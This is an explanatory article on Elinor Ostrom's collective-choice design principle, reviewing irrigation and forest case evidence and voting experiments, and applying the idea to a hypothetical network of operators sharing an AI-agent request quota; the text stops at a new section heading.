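# Collective-choice arrangements: giving those affected by rules a part in changing them, from shared resources to networks of AI agents

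## Ostrom's principle and the three levels of rules

A collective-choice arrangement is the part of a group's rules that determines who may change the other rules, and how. The phrase comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who studied how farmers, fishers and herders manage shared water, fish and pasture. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) compared communities that had kept such resources going for generations. One feature they shared was that most of the people who lived under the everyday rules could take part in changing them. Organisations that run AI agents now share computing services under common rules, and somebody must have the authority to change those rules too.

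### Common-pool resources

It is difficult to keep people from using a common-pool resource, and whatever one person takes leaves less for others. Examples include fishing grounds, grazing meadows, groundwater basins and irrigation systems. A weather forecast is not a common-pool resource, because any number of people can use it without using it up. Ostrom distinguishes the resource system, such as a canal, from the units it yields, such as water. Many farmers can share the canal, but the water one farmer puts on a field is not available to the others.

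Overuse is the familiar problem. Ostrom's doctoral research was on the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where a rival could pump whatever water a pumper left in the ground. Pumpers gained nothing by holding back, and each one's withdrawals lowered the water table and raised everyone else's pumping costs. Near the coast, heavy pumping also drew in seawater, which could permanently ruin a basin. Upkeep is a different problem. Someone has to clear and repair a canal, and every farmer on it benefits whether or not he helped.

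Theorists usually modelled these situations as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, though both would do better if both cooperated. Many policy writers concluded that an outside authority had to regulate the resource or divide it into private property. Ostrom wrote that the models predict well where people can neither communicate nor alter the rules, and gave the collapse of the Pacific sardine fishery as an example. She objected to analysts applying them to small communities whose members talk to each other constantly and can alter the rules.

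Changing the rules is hard. Someone has to devise new ones, although everybody shares the gain, users have to believe each other's promises to keep them, and someone has to check that they do. Ostrom writes the problem of promises as a comparison. Let C be what a farmer gains on a given occasion by keeping the rules, and B what he gains by breaking them. In a drought B may be far larger than C, since one stolen turn of water can save a crop. Keeping the rules is the better choice only if C > B − S, where S is the penalty, which applies only if someone notices the theft.

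### Eight principles from long-lived cases

By the late 1980s Ostrom's colleagues had assembled a bibliography of nearly 5,000 case studies, scattered across anthropology, rural sociology, history and half a dozen other fields. To explain success, she chose a handful of long-lasting institutions that managed mountain meadows and forests in Switzerland and Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000.

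Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the surviving institutions had in common, but found none (Ostrom 2005, *Understanding Institutional Diversity*). In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a household could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. In one Japanese village, each household sent one adult to cut winter fodder on an appointed day, and nobody could start before the temple bell rang. The cases did share more abstract features, which she called "design principles". These are conditions that help explain why an institution sustains its resource and why its users keep following its rules from one generation to the next.

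Ostrom listed eight design principles, the third of which is collective choice. Under the others, the boundaries of the resource and of its membership are clear, and rules on taking from the resource fit local conditions and match what users contribute. Monitors are users or answer to them. Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the offence, and users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to organise. The eighth principle applies only to larger systems, which organise themselves in nested layers.

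Ostrom chose cases because they had lasted, but the features they shared might be just as common among cases that failed. She therefore also checked the list against fragile and failed cases, including fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia, and judged the contrast strong enough to justify more research. *Ostrom Design Principles*, a summary now published by her research centre, the Ostrom Workshop, adds that failed cases usually lack these features. Ostrom acknowledged that her 1990 comparison covered a small number of cases. Other researchers have since tested the third principle on its own, in villages and in laboratories.

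### The wording of the third principle

Ostrom wrote in 1990 that "most individuals affected by the operational rules can participate in modifying the operational rules." Operational rules govern everyday conduct, such as how much water a farmer may take and when.

"Most" does not mean a precise majority, since Ostrom uses it interchangeably with "many". The 2005 book has "Many" in its list of principles but "most" in the discussion a few pages later, and another restatement, *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, keeps "Most". "Individuals" is also loose. In the Japanese villages the household held the rights, its head sat in the assembly, and a large family had no more say than a small one. Some villages gave political rights to nearly every household and others to a narrower group.

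The principle concerns people "affected by the operational rules". In the 1990 cases these were almost exactly the users themselves, because Ostrom limited her analysis to situations in which the users' actions had no significant effect on people living outside the range of the resource. When a rule has consequences for people who don't use the resource, people disagree about who counts as affected. Communities in Ostrom's own cases decided for themselves whom to include. Under Törbel's articles of 1483, a stranger who bought land in the village gained no right to the common pasture, and the existing inhabitants decided whether to admit him.

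"Can participate" means that people have an opportunity to take part, whether or not they use it. The 2005 discussion uses the stricter phrase "authorized to participate", which makes the opportunity a right that does not depend on an official's goodwill. Neither wording specifies how people should participate. All the citizens of Törbel voted on the village statutes, while Spanish irrigators left much to officers they elected. McGinnis (2020), in *Updated Guide to IAD and the Language of the Ostrom Workshop*, describes a more demanding ideal of self-governance, in which members take an active part in at least the most important decisions about their own governance.

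The key word in the principle is "modifying". Consultation gives people a hearing before a decision but no power over it. Suppose a water agency listens to every farmer on the canal and then sets the rotation as it sees fit. It has consulted the farmers, but they still cannot modify the rotation. To meet the principle, they would need a share in the decision itself, such as a vote on the new rotation, a veto over it, or the power to elect and dismiss the people who adopt it. If the farmers object and the agency's rotation takes effect anyway, they were only consulted. Ostrom describes people in that position as stuck in a single-tier world, where they can choose the best strategy within the rules but cannot change them.

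Ostrom values the power to modify rules because people who deal with the resource and with one another every day find out which rules fail. If they can change those rules easily, the rules come to fit local conditions. Her argument is about revising rules over time at least as much as agreeing on them at the start, since, she remarks, almost nobody gets the operational rules right at the first attempt.

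### Operational, collective-choice and constitutional rules

Every rule depends on another rule that determines how it can be changed. Ostrom distinguishes three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday conduct. Collective-choice rules determine who may change the operational rules, and how. Constitutional rules determine who may change the collective-choice rules, and how. She compares these levels to layers of software in a computer, and the resource to the hardware. What a program can do depends on the software beneath it and finally on the hardware.

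Deeper rules are usually harder and more expensive to change. This helps people plan, because they need to know roughly what to expect of each other. Theory doesn't fix the number of levels at three. The 2005 book allows for a fourth, at which people settle who will represent them in making a constitution, but says that three are enough for most practical purposes.

The levels describe kinds of decision, and the same people may move between them in one conversation. Two groundwater pumpers who complain about falling water levels are talking about operations. When one of them proposes a limit on pumping, they have moved to collective choice. Collective choice may take place in a legislature or a court, but Ostrom also counts a local coffeehouse if users change their working rules there. She defines working rules as those that people know, monitor and enforce, which may differ a good deal from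 written law.

The irrigators of Valencia, on Spain's Mediterranean coast, use rules at all three levels. Eight main canals carry water from the Turia River to about 16,000 hectares of farmland, most of it in plots smaller than a hectare. Rain is scarce and irregular. The irrigators on seven of the canals govern themselves as separate communities.

Their main operational rule is a queue. When water is low, as it usually is, farmers along a channel take turns in a fixed order, from head to tail. On his turn, a farmer opens his gate and takes as much water as his crops need, with no time limit, as long as he wastes none. If he isn't ready when the water arrives, he waits for the next round. The rule is easy to police because the next farmer in line is standing nearby and has every reason to watch.

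Rules about who decides form the collective-choice level. The farmers who own land with water rights meet every second or third year to elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on the canal. In modern times they also elect an executive committee of delegates from the canal's main service areas, which decides when to close the canal for maintenance and how to organise the work. The syndics of the seven canals hold a public water court outside the cathedral every Thursday, and afterwards they may sit as a second body to decide when to start the low-water procedures. In an extraordinary drought, the crops in greatest need get water first, whatever their place in the queue. The farmers' elected officers therefore decide which set of operational rules is in force, under a plan made in advance.

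An example of the constitutional level dates from 29 May 1435, when 84 irrigators from two of the canals met in a monastery to draw up and approve formal regulations. These set out which officials the irrigators would elect and how, which decided who would hold power over the everyday rules from then on. They also covered the sharing of water in good and bad years, maintenance duties and fines. A single document can thus contain rules of every level, and a rule's level depends on what it governs. The right to water in Valencia goes with the land, so a person who lived beside the canal but owned no irrigated plot could not vote for the syndic.

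The third principle applies only to the collective-choice rules, because it requires that people have a part in changing operational rules. It does not cover who can change the collective-choice rules themselves, so a community could satisfy it in full while an outside power remained free to abolish its assembly. The seventh principle, on the right to organise, gives some protection against that, but it requires only that governments not challenge the users' institutions.

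### The limits of Ostrom's claim

In 1990 Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that they were necessary for an institution to last. She did not claim that the institutions were optimal, and doubted that anyone could measure whether they were. The principles are regularities that an observer found afterwards, and she did not suppose that the villagers had worked from them.

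The design principles are not sufficient either, and this holds for the third principle in particular. Ostrom argues that the users' role in designing their rules cannot explain why people born centuries later obey them, or why the original designers kept to them when tempted to break them. The other principles are also needed to explain this, especially monitoring and graduated penalties. In Castellón, a Spanish irrigation community organised much like Valencia, the surviving fifteenth-century books of fines record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigating households each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, and roughly 200 thefts were recorded. That is a theft rate of 0.8 per cent, which would still be low if the guards had missed three thefts out of four. The farmers kept their own rules remarkably well, but they were under constant watch by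 guards who issued more than one fine a day.

By 2005 Ostrom was warning more bluntly that institutions that meet the principles can still fail when population, technology or markets change too fast, or when a new generation keeps the formal rules but forgets the reasons for them. Participation can also go wrong, because a local elite with the power to make rules can be expected to favour itself. She objected to planners who would turn the list into a standard project design, and recast the principles as questions for users to ask about their own system. The third principle became a question about how to widen participation in key decisions. Her successors are uneasy about the word "design" itself. McGinnis advises against using it in the name of the school's analytical framework, because it suggests that analysts can give communities unbiased advice on how to improve themselves. The Ostrom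 Workshop's summary page nevertheless calls the principles "best practices", which is hard to reconcile with this caution.

Scale and setting also limit the claim. The largest system in the 1990 book had about 15,000 users, and each system lay within a single country. In the long-lived cases, people farmed the same plots year after year, expected their grandchildren to inherit them, and had reputations to lose. Anyone who applies the third principle to a different kind of community has to ask how much those conditions contributed to the systems' success.

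### Agent networks and a hypothetical example

An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that works on a task by taking actions such as querying a database or sending messages, without a person directing each step. An agent network is a set of such agents, usually run by several organisations, that interact or share resources under common rules. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and is responsible for it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. For example, a travel company that runs a booking agent is its operator, and the customer whose trip the agent books is its principal. A firm that runs agents for its own purposes is both operator and principal.

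The things that members of a network may share resemble a common-pool resource to different degrees. A request quota, which caps the number of calls a service will answer in an hour, comes closest, since each call one agent makes leaves one fewer for the rest. Shared tools, the software that agents call on to do their work, have limited capacity in much the same way. Attention is also limited, because a person or an agent that reads one message has less time for the next. A registry, the directory that lists agents and tools so that others can find them, is more like the weather forecast, because looking up an entry uses nothing up. But junk entries can spoil the directory for everyone, so somebody has to keep it clean. When Ostrom explained in 1990 why users are tempted to leave maintenance to others, her examples included a computer system as well as an irrigation canal and a bridge.

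Keeping a fisher off the open sea is expensive, but the company that hosts a digital service can often shut out a user by cancelling a password. Whoever controls access therefore starts with a power that few irrigators ever held over one another. Those who remain inside still face the dilemma. Ostrom notes that when a fixed group shares a resource and each member acts alone, the members will over-invest in whatever the rules leave unrestricted.

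In a hypothetical network, six operators, A to F, run 1,000 agents between them and share a data service that answers at most 100,000 requests an hour. If every agent sends 150 requests an hour, the service must refuse a third of them, so each operator has a reason to send its own requests early and often. An operational rule that divides the capacity would help, but the operators will not easily agree on one.

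| Operator | Agents | Requests per hour, equal share for each agent | Requests per hour, equal share for each operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 60,000 | 16,667 |
| B | 200 | 20,000 | 16,667 |
| C | 100 | 10,000 | 16,667 |
| D | 50 | 5,000 | 16,667 |
| E | 30 | 3,000 | 16,667 |
| F | 20 | 2,000 | 16,667 |

If each operator got an equal share, each of A's agents would have about 28 requests an hour and each of F's would have 833. Giving each agent an equal share looks fairer to A but encourages the over-investment that Ostrom describes. If F started 20 more agents, the total number of agents would rise to 1,020 and each agent's share would fall from 100 requests to about 98. F's allowance would nearly double, to about 3,920 requests, and A would lose almost 1,200 without having done anything.

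Any division the network adopts is an operational rule. A rule that lets the six operators replace it by a vote would be a collective-choice rule, and a rule about who may change that voting procedure would be a constitutional rule. If the company that hosts the service alone can change the voting procedure, the operators can vote on quotas only as long as the company lets them.

The service also holds records on 5,000 people who don't run an agent. They send no requests, so the way the quota is divided doesn't directly affect them. But a rule about which records the agents may read, or how long an operator may keep copies, would affect all of them.

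## Evidence that a say in the rules changes how people behave

The long-lived institutions that Ostrom studied usually let their members change the everyday rules, but they might have lasted for some other reason. To test whether taking part matters, researchers have compared villages, irrigation systems and forests where different people make the rules. They have also run experiments in which some groups of students vote on a rule and others receive the same rule from a computer.

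### Why taking part might matter

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, link the third principle to users' local knowledge, as Ostrom does. A farmer at the far end of a canal knows, without any extra effort, in which weeks the water fails to reach him. If this explains the benefit of participation, communities that write their own rules should have better ones. But consultation would then work as well as a vote, because an official who listened carefully to users could write an equally good rule.

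Rules also go out of date. Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, argues that when most users have no part in revising the rules, nobody takes full account of the costs and benefits that different users see. If so, participation should matter little while conditions are stable but a great deal after a drought, a new crop or a new road to market. It would also follow that letting users vote once on a rule they can't change later achieves little.

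Exclusion may also lead to cheating. In Ostrom's account, some users feel that they lose more from the system than they gain. If they cannot make a serious proposal for change, they may break the rules whenever they get the chance. Others notice and do the same, until enforcement becomes very expensive or the system fails. This explanation gives a sharper prediction than local knowledge does, namely that people will obey a rule better if they chose it than if someone else imposed the same rule. They should also be more willing to watch their neighbours and report violations.

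A person can take part in changing a rule and still dislike the result. Ostrom compares what a user gets under the old rules, BO, with what he expects under the new ones, BN. His incentive to change is D = BN − BO. He also faces the costs of agreeing on new rules (C1), adjusting to them in the short term (C2), and monitoring and maintaining them over the long term (C3). A new rule is feasible if D > C1 + C2 + C3 for every member of some coalition large enough to adopt it. The collective-choice rule determines how large that coalition must be. Under majority rule, a majority can impose losses on everyone else.

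Suppose the six operators in the hypothetical network vote on whether to replace an equal share for each agent with an equal share for each operator. C, D, E and F would gain, and they have four of the six votes. Operator A's allowance would fall from 60,000 requests an hour to 16,667, giving it a strong reason to evade the quota even though it had a vote. Ostrom expects enforcement to cost much more when many users lose from a change. She adds that a winning coalition has more reason to treat the losers gently if it must pay for enforcement itself than if an outside authority enforces the rules.

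People can also learn from a vote what others intend. Many people will hold back only if they expect their neighbours to do the same, and a majority vote for restraint gives them reason to expect this. If a vote does nothing more, publishing the results of an opinion poll should work just as well. Kamei (2016), in *Democracy and resilient pro-social behavioral change*, separates this signalling effect from a selection effect, which arises because people who vote for a rule may be the ones who would have obeyed it anyway. He calls whatever remains the "democracy premium". The three effects are almost impossible to separate in a village, because nobody knows how the villagers would have behaved under the same rule without a vote.

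### Counting successes and failures

Cox and colleagues carried out the broadest test of the third principle in the field. They searched for studies published after Ostrom's 1990 book that bore on her principles, whether or not the studies mentioned them, and found 91. Of these, 46 described particular communities in detail, 28 combined findings from several cases, eight were statistical and nine were mainly theoretical. Two coders scored how far each study supported the principles as a whole, from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and kept the lower score when they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so abstract arguments about the principles accounted for much of the criticism.

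The detailed studies also yielded 77 cases, each covering a community or set of communities that managed a resource. For each case, the coders recorded whether the author reported successful long-term management or a clear failure. They then recorded whether each principle was present or absent, and left the entry blank if the author did not mention it or was too vague. When their impression differed from the author's, they followed the author.

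Forty-nine cases had an entry for both the outcome and the third principle.

| Outcome | Most affected people could help change the rules | They could not |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 6 |
| Failure | 7 | 16 |

Communities succeeded in 20 of the 27 cases where the principle was present (74 per cent) and in 6 of the 22 where it was absent (27 per cent). If participation and success were unrelated, an association this strong would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. Overall, 36 of the 49 cases fit the principle, meaning that the community either succeeded with it or did not succeed without it.

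Cox and colleagues also report phi, a measure of association between two yes-or-no variables. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. Here it is

φ = (20 × 16 − 6 × 7) / √(26 × 23 × 27 × 22) ≈ 0.47,

where the numbers under the root are the totals of the rows and columns. This is a middling result. Cox and colleagues split three of Ostrom's eight principles in two, which made eleven items, and collective choice came sixth. The strongest association, 0.79, was with having monitors who are users themselves or answer to them.

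The count was more favorable in an earlier version of the review, the working paper *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas, 2009). It covered 112 studies and counted 53 cases that supported the third principle and 9 that did not, a ratio of almost six to one. The 2010 article is a revision of that paper, so the two counts are not independent. The published figures deserve more weight because the article sets stricter rules for what counts as a case and when to leave an entry blank.

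Some cases show how hard the coding was. In Endabeg, a village in Tanzania, residents belonged to an assembly meant to make decisions about communal grazing land, but it had no effective control over the land, and the management failed. In a failed forest scheme in the Indian state of Maharashtra, few people came to meetings and most of the women took no part in making rules. A critic could reply that both communities formally had a say. If a researcher calls an assembly "ineffective" partly because the pasture is in ruins, the link between participation and success becomes true by definition. Cox and colleagues could not fully guard against this, because they relied on the judgements in the original studies.

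### Surveys of irrigation systems and forests

A survey that uses the same questions everywhere can avoid some of these problems. Ostrom describes Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by farmers and others by a national agency. Lam measured the physical condition of each system, the water available in different seasons and the productivity of the land. After he allowed for differences in terrain, size and number of farmers, the farmer-governed systems did significantly better on all three measures. The form of governance explained more of the variation than anything else in his analysis. Many of the agency systems had expensive modern engineering, while farmers typically built their dams from mud, trees and stones.

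Lam's comparison does not isolate the effect of having a say in the rules. Farmers who govern their own canal also choose the monitors, punish offenders, maintain the canal and have long-standing claims to the system. Any of these could account for part of the difference.

Bardhan's survey of 48 irrigation communities in South India, reported in *Irrigation and Cooperation* (2000), bears more directly on the third principle. Farmers were less likely to break irrigation rules they had made themselves. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman cite this result in *Institutions and Behavior* (2010) as one reason for their own experiment. Ostrom's 2005 book adds that canals were in worse repair where farmers thought a local elite had made the rules.

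Cooperation in Bardhan's villages also varied with many other factors. According to Bardhan's *Water Community* (2000), a chapter on a survey in Tamil Nadu, farmers cooperated less where landholdings were unequal and where the village had close links to towns or markets. They cooperated more in small and socially similar groups, where guards watched the water, where farmers shared costs in proportion, and where the village was in conflict with other villages over water. Such a conflict might well lead farmers both to attend meetings and to keep the rules, even if the meetings had no effect.

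*Social and Ecological Synergy* (Persha, Agrawal and Chhatre, 2011) compared 84 forest sites in six countries of East Africa and South Asia. It measured both the variety of tree species and the forest's contribution to local livelihoods, since a community can protect its trees by keeping poor people out. Sites where local users took part in making the forest rules were more likely to do well on both measures. This makes it harder to argue that participation merely shifts the burden of conservation onto some people, though the sites also differed in other ways that could have affected the results.

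### Could something else explain the pattern?

Ostrom compared her surviving cases with only a few that had failed. Cox and colleagues compared 49 cases, 23 of them failures, and most of the failures lacked the third principle. This answers the simplest form of the objection that Ostrom picked survivors. But researchers still choose which communities to study, and they may never visit a village that gave up on its canal decades ago.

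Researchers who admire Ostrom's principles might also look harder for participation in places that are doing well. Cox and colleagues have some evidence against this. Among their 91 studies, the 31 that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more on average (3.97) than the 60 that evaluated them openly (3.60). The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but if enthusiasm for Ostrom had driven the results, the studies that evaluated her principles openly should have supported them more.

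Missing information is a more serious weakness. The comparison for the third principle leaves out 28 of the 77 cases because the author's account left the outcome, the participation or both unclear. Authors may have been more likely to mention participation where it seemed to matter. By a rough calculation, if the missing cases divide evenly between successes and failures, about 18 of the 28 (64%) would have to contradict the principle before the association could plausibly be due to chance, and nearly all would have to contradict it to cancel the association. Only 13 of the 49 known cases (27%) contradict it. The result would therefore hold even if the missing cases were considerably less favourable by chance, but not if they were strongly biased.

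The 77 cases are also not all separate communities. Cox and colleagues let a community count twice if an author described it in two periods, for instance when it had once managed its forest well and later struggled with the timber trade. That is a sensible way to record change, but statistical tests of this kind assume that each case is independent.

Cause and effect could also run the other way. People may go to meetings because the canal is full, and stop going once it runs dry. Cox and colleagues describe a clear case of this with a different principle. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre studied 95 community forests in India and found that those with guards were in worse condition than those without. They concluded that villagers hired guards because their forests were already in trouble. Villagers might also call more meetings when a resource is in trouble, and then a simple comparison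 would make participation look less useful than it is.

Trust and equality might produce both participation and good management. Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, whose criticism Cox and colleagues discuss, argued that the members of Ostrom's successful communities were all vulnerable to one another, and that this shared trait was more basic than her principles. Such people can probably set up an assembly, but they would probably treat each other decently even without one.

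Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson (2002), in *Unequal Irrigators*, cite a study of ten irrigation groups in Tamil Nadu in which farmers were more likely to form a water users' association when their farms were similar in size. But inequality can sometimes help. In the Ceylonese village of Pul Eliya, each farmer had to clean a length of canal in proportion to his land. A large landowner in such a system may gain enough from a clean canal to do his share even if nobody else does. Such a system could work well without giving most farmers a say, and Cox and colleagues found six successes of that general kind. Bardhan and Dayton-Johnson point out that case studies of one or two villages cannot separate such influences, so they prefer surveys of many systems. Surveys can adjust for the differences that researchers think to measure, but trust is difficult to measure and other differences go unnoticed.

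### Communication and chosen penalties in the laboratory

Researchers can decide who gets a vote in an experiment, but not in a survey. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used early experiments to examine a common assumption in political theory, that people cannot make believable promises when strongly tempted unless an outside power enforces them. The title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are only words.

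The experimenters put students in groups of eight and gave each student tokens to invest over many rounds. One investment paid a fixed return. The other was a common-pool resource, which paid well if the group used it lightly and badly if everybody invested heavily. In the basic version the students could not talk, and they heavily over-invested in the common-pool resource. Other groups could talk face to face, pay a fee to fine one another, or do both. Some groups could also decide for themselves, after a discussion, whether to adopt a system of fines.

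Talk helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce what the students agreed. Ostrom's 2000 article summarised the laboratory evidence similarly, saying that people who could communicate reached agreements, kept to them and came much closer to the best use of the resource. Fines without talk worked badly because the students spent so much on punishing each other that they wiped out the gains. The groups that talked and then chose their own fines did best. They earned close to the maximum possible, and few of their members broke the agreement.

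Those results fit the idea that people obey and police rules they chose. But the groups that adopted fines had selected themselves, so the students in them may have been keener on cooperation to begin with, or may have had a better discussion. The same problem affects several later experiments in which fines and rewards worked better after a vote. To measure the effect of choosing, an experimenter needs to compare people who wanted a rule and got it through a vote with people who wanted it just as much but got it some other way.

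### The same rule, chosen or imposed

In 2006, Dal Bó and colleagues recruited 276 students at Brown University in the United States and put them in groups of four. For ten rounds, the students played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, changing partners within the group after each round. The table shows the points a student earned and how a fine changed them.

| Own choice | Partner's choice | Points without the fine | Points with the fine |
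|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 50 | 50 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 10 | 10 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 60 | 48 |
| Defect | Defect | 40 | 40 |

Without the fine, a student always earned more by defecting. The fine took 12 points from anyone who defected against a cooperator, so that cooperating became the better reply to a cooperative partner. It did not remove the risk of meeting a defector. If p is the chance that the partner cooperates, a student should cooperate only when

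50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p),

which requires p to be above 30/32, or about 94 per cent. A student therefore needed to be very confident in the others before the fine gave him a selfish reason to cooperate.

After ten rounds, cooperation had fallen to 7 per cent. Each student then voted on whether to introduce the fine, and 53 per cent voted for it. The computer randomly selected whether a group's votes would count. If they counted, the majority won, and the computer broke any tie. If they didn't, the computer randomly selected whether the group would face the fine. The students learned whether their votes had counted and which payoffs they would face, but not how many people had voted each way.

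Because everyone voted, the experimenters could compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in where the fine came from. In the first round after the vote, students who faced the fine cooperated at these rates.

| Student's own vote | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% (55 students) | 58% (33 students) |
| Against the fine | 41% (17 students) | 42% (31 students) |
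| All | 72% | 50% |

Among students who had voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 percentage points higher when the group's vote had brought it in. Among those who had voted against it, the source of the fine made no difference in that round. When there was no fine and the original payoffs stayed in place, it also made no significant difference whether the group's vote had decided this. The vote made the fine more effective, at first only among students who had wanted it, but did not make students more cooperative in general.

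Cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted for the fine than in groups that voted it down. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 8 per cent of this difference to selection, two thirds to the fine itself and roughly a quarter to the group having chosen it. An outside authority that imposed the same fine would therefore have secured most of the gain, though letting the group choose still added a substantial amount.

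For students who had voted for the fine, the effect lasted through all ten remaining rounds. Having chosen the fine raised their cooperation by an estimated 20 to 32 points in each round, although the estimates for single rounds were imprecise. Students who had voted against it also began to cooperate more. From the third to the sixth round after the vote, their cooperation was about 30 points higher where the group had chosen the fine, partly because they kept meeting cooperative partners, but the difference then faded.

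Information about other people's votes accounts for only about a fifth of the vote's effect, judging by an experiment that Dal Bó and colleagues ran in 2009 with another 148 students. A student who sees the fine win knows that at least two of the four group members voted for it, which might bring her closer to the 94 per cent confidence she needs. In the new experiment, the computer nearly always ignored the votes, but it told each group either that at least two members had voted for the fine or that at most two had. Students who had voted for the fine, had been told that at least two members had done so and had the fine imposed on them cooperated 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent in the original groups whose votes had counted.

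This test is a little weaker because it compares students from sessions nearly three years apart, but another result also suggests that the vote did not work mainly as information. If it had, students who were good at reasoning should have responded to it most. Among supporters of the fine with high scores on a mathematics test, 77 per cent cooperated when the group had chosen the fine and 76 per cent when the computer had imposed it. Among those with lower scores, the figures were 86 and 38 per cent. The experimenters suggest that a shared decision may establish a norm, or give people an obvious point on which to coordinate, but their data do not show which.

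They also compared whole groups with tied votes, where luck decided whether and how the fine was introduced. Groups cooperated 52 per cent of the time when the fine came through the vote and 44 per cent when the computer imposed it. The comparison covered only six groups of one kind and five of the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The case for an effect therefore rests on how individuals behaved.

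### A reanalysis and a null result

Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, returned to the same data with a simpler method, which does not require people to vote when their votes will not count. In groups that chose the fine, 80 per cent of its supporters and 40 per cent of its opponents cooperated. Supporters made up 75 per cent of those groups but only 53 per cent of all the voters, so the raw average of 70 per cent exaggerates how ordinary students behaved. With supporters and opponents weighted by their share of all voters, the figure is

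0.53 × 80 + 0.47 × 40 ≈ 61 per cent.

Where the computer had imposed the fine, 48 per cent cooperated, so the raw gap of 22 points shrinks to about 13. The result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p = 0.04), but not if the 2009 sessions are left out (p = 0.07). This was a check on the method and adds no new evidence that the effect exists.

Dal Bó and colleagues showed how misleading a raw comparison can be by simulating an experiment in which choosing a rule had no effect on anyone. Comparing groups that voted for a rule with groups that received it at random still produced a statistically significant effect in about 85 per cent of the simulations. The weighting removed nearly all of these false results. It worked less well when members of a group resembled each other, as neighbours in a village tend to, and then gave a false result in about 15 per cent of the simulations.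 Researchers would have to deal with this problem to apply the method to real communities.

A new experiment in the same article found no effect. At the University of York in England, 216 students spent 20 minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers for a flat £8, with the internet available as a distraction. In a second round, each group of three received either the flat payment again or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment scheme, and the computer chose for the others.

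Where the computer chose the scheme, students averaged 41 correct answers when paid by results and 21 with the flat payment. Students whose group had voted for payment by results averaged 6.8 more than those given it by the computer, but part of this gap arose because the people who voted for it were better at the task. After the weighting, the gap was 3.5 answers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21).

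In the York task, unlike the Brown game, nobody's earnings depended on what anyone else did. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that a vote may matter only where people have to form expectations about each other, because small changes in one person's behaviour then spread to the rest. They mention an experiment by Mellizo, Carpenter and Matthews (2014) that fits this idea. Workers chose between sharing revenue and competing in a tournament, so their earnings depended on each other, and choosing the scheme raised output. If the suggestion is right, it favours the third principle, since users of a common-pool resource depend on each other by definition. But the researchers offered this explanation after seeing a null result, and the York and Brown experiments also differed in task, country and group size.

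### From small groups to larger ones

The voting experiments test only some of the reasons for giving people a say. The students chose between two rules that somebody else had written, in a game whose payoffs they could read from a table. They had no local knowledge to contribute and could not revise the rule if it disappointed them. The experiments support the claim that people obey a rule better when they have chosen it, and are evidence against the view that a vote is mainly a signal. They do not test whether users write better rules or correct them sooner, and the evidence for those claims still comes from the comparisons between villages.

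The groups at Brown had four members each and met for little more than half an hour. Dal Bó and colleagues think their results are most useful for small settings such as villages and workplaces. One vote has a good chance of deciding the outcome in a group of four but almost none in a community of several thousand, where people may feel much less that the rule is their own.

Field evidence on group size is mixed. Lam found no relation between the number of farmers and performance in Nepalese irrigation systems with up to 475 irrigators. Shui Yan Tang also found none in 37 farmer-governed irrigation systems with 7 to 300 users. Bardhan, however, found more cooperation in smaller groups. Agrawal's study of forest institutions found that the smallest groups were worse at monitoring than medium-sized ones. Ostrom's working guess was that performance first improves with group size and then declines.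 Cox and colleagues thought it plausible that participation also helps in larger systems, but they could not test this because they had studied only community-managed resources.

In all these cases, the people who helped choose the rule also had to obey it. In an agent network, operators choose the rule and their agents have to follow it. If operator A votes for a quota, its 600 agents send the requests, and they may have no information about the vote unless A supplies it. A's own commitment could still matter, because A decides how to configure its agents and whether to correct them when they exceed the quota. Researchers can put language models in the students' place to test whether the agents themselves would behave differently after a vote.

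## Who counts as affected, and whether AI agents do

In the voting experiments at Brown and York, the researchers decided who belonged to each group before anyone voted. A real community has to decide for itself who its members are, and it cannot do that by a vote unless somebody has already decided who may vote. Political philosophers call this the boundary problem.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes a regress. If a second body chooses the members of the first, someone has to choose the members of the second, and so on without end. Suppose the hypothetical network has to decide whether the 5,000 people on record should have a vote. If only the six operators vote on this, they may well refuse. If the 5,000 people vote as well, they can admit themselves. The result depends on who votes, and the network can't settle that with another vote, because it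 would first have to decide who votes in that one.

Some philosophers think that the problem has no solution and that the choice of members is largely arbitrary. A conservative may then want to keep existing groups, since redrawing them only replaces one arbitrary line with another, while a radical may want every boundary to stay open to challenge from the people it excludes. Miller rejects both conclusions, because people have redrawn boundaries in ways that made democracy work better, and because a group that disputes its own membership forever will struggle to make consistent decisions.

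Miller points out that changing the membership is only one remedy. A group also has to settle where its decisions apply and which issues it may decide. Oxford's city council decides on rubbish collection but not on health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that. If the operators' rules harm the people whose personal records they cover, the network could give those people a vote or stop the operators from making rules about personal records.

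### The all-affected principle

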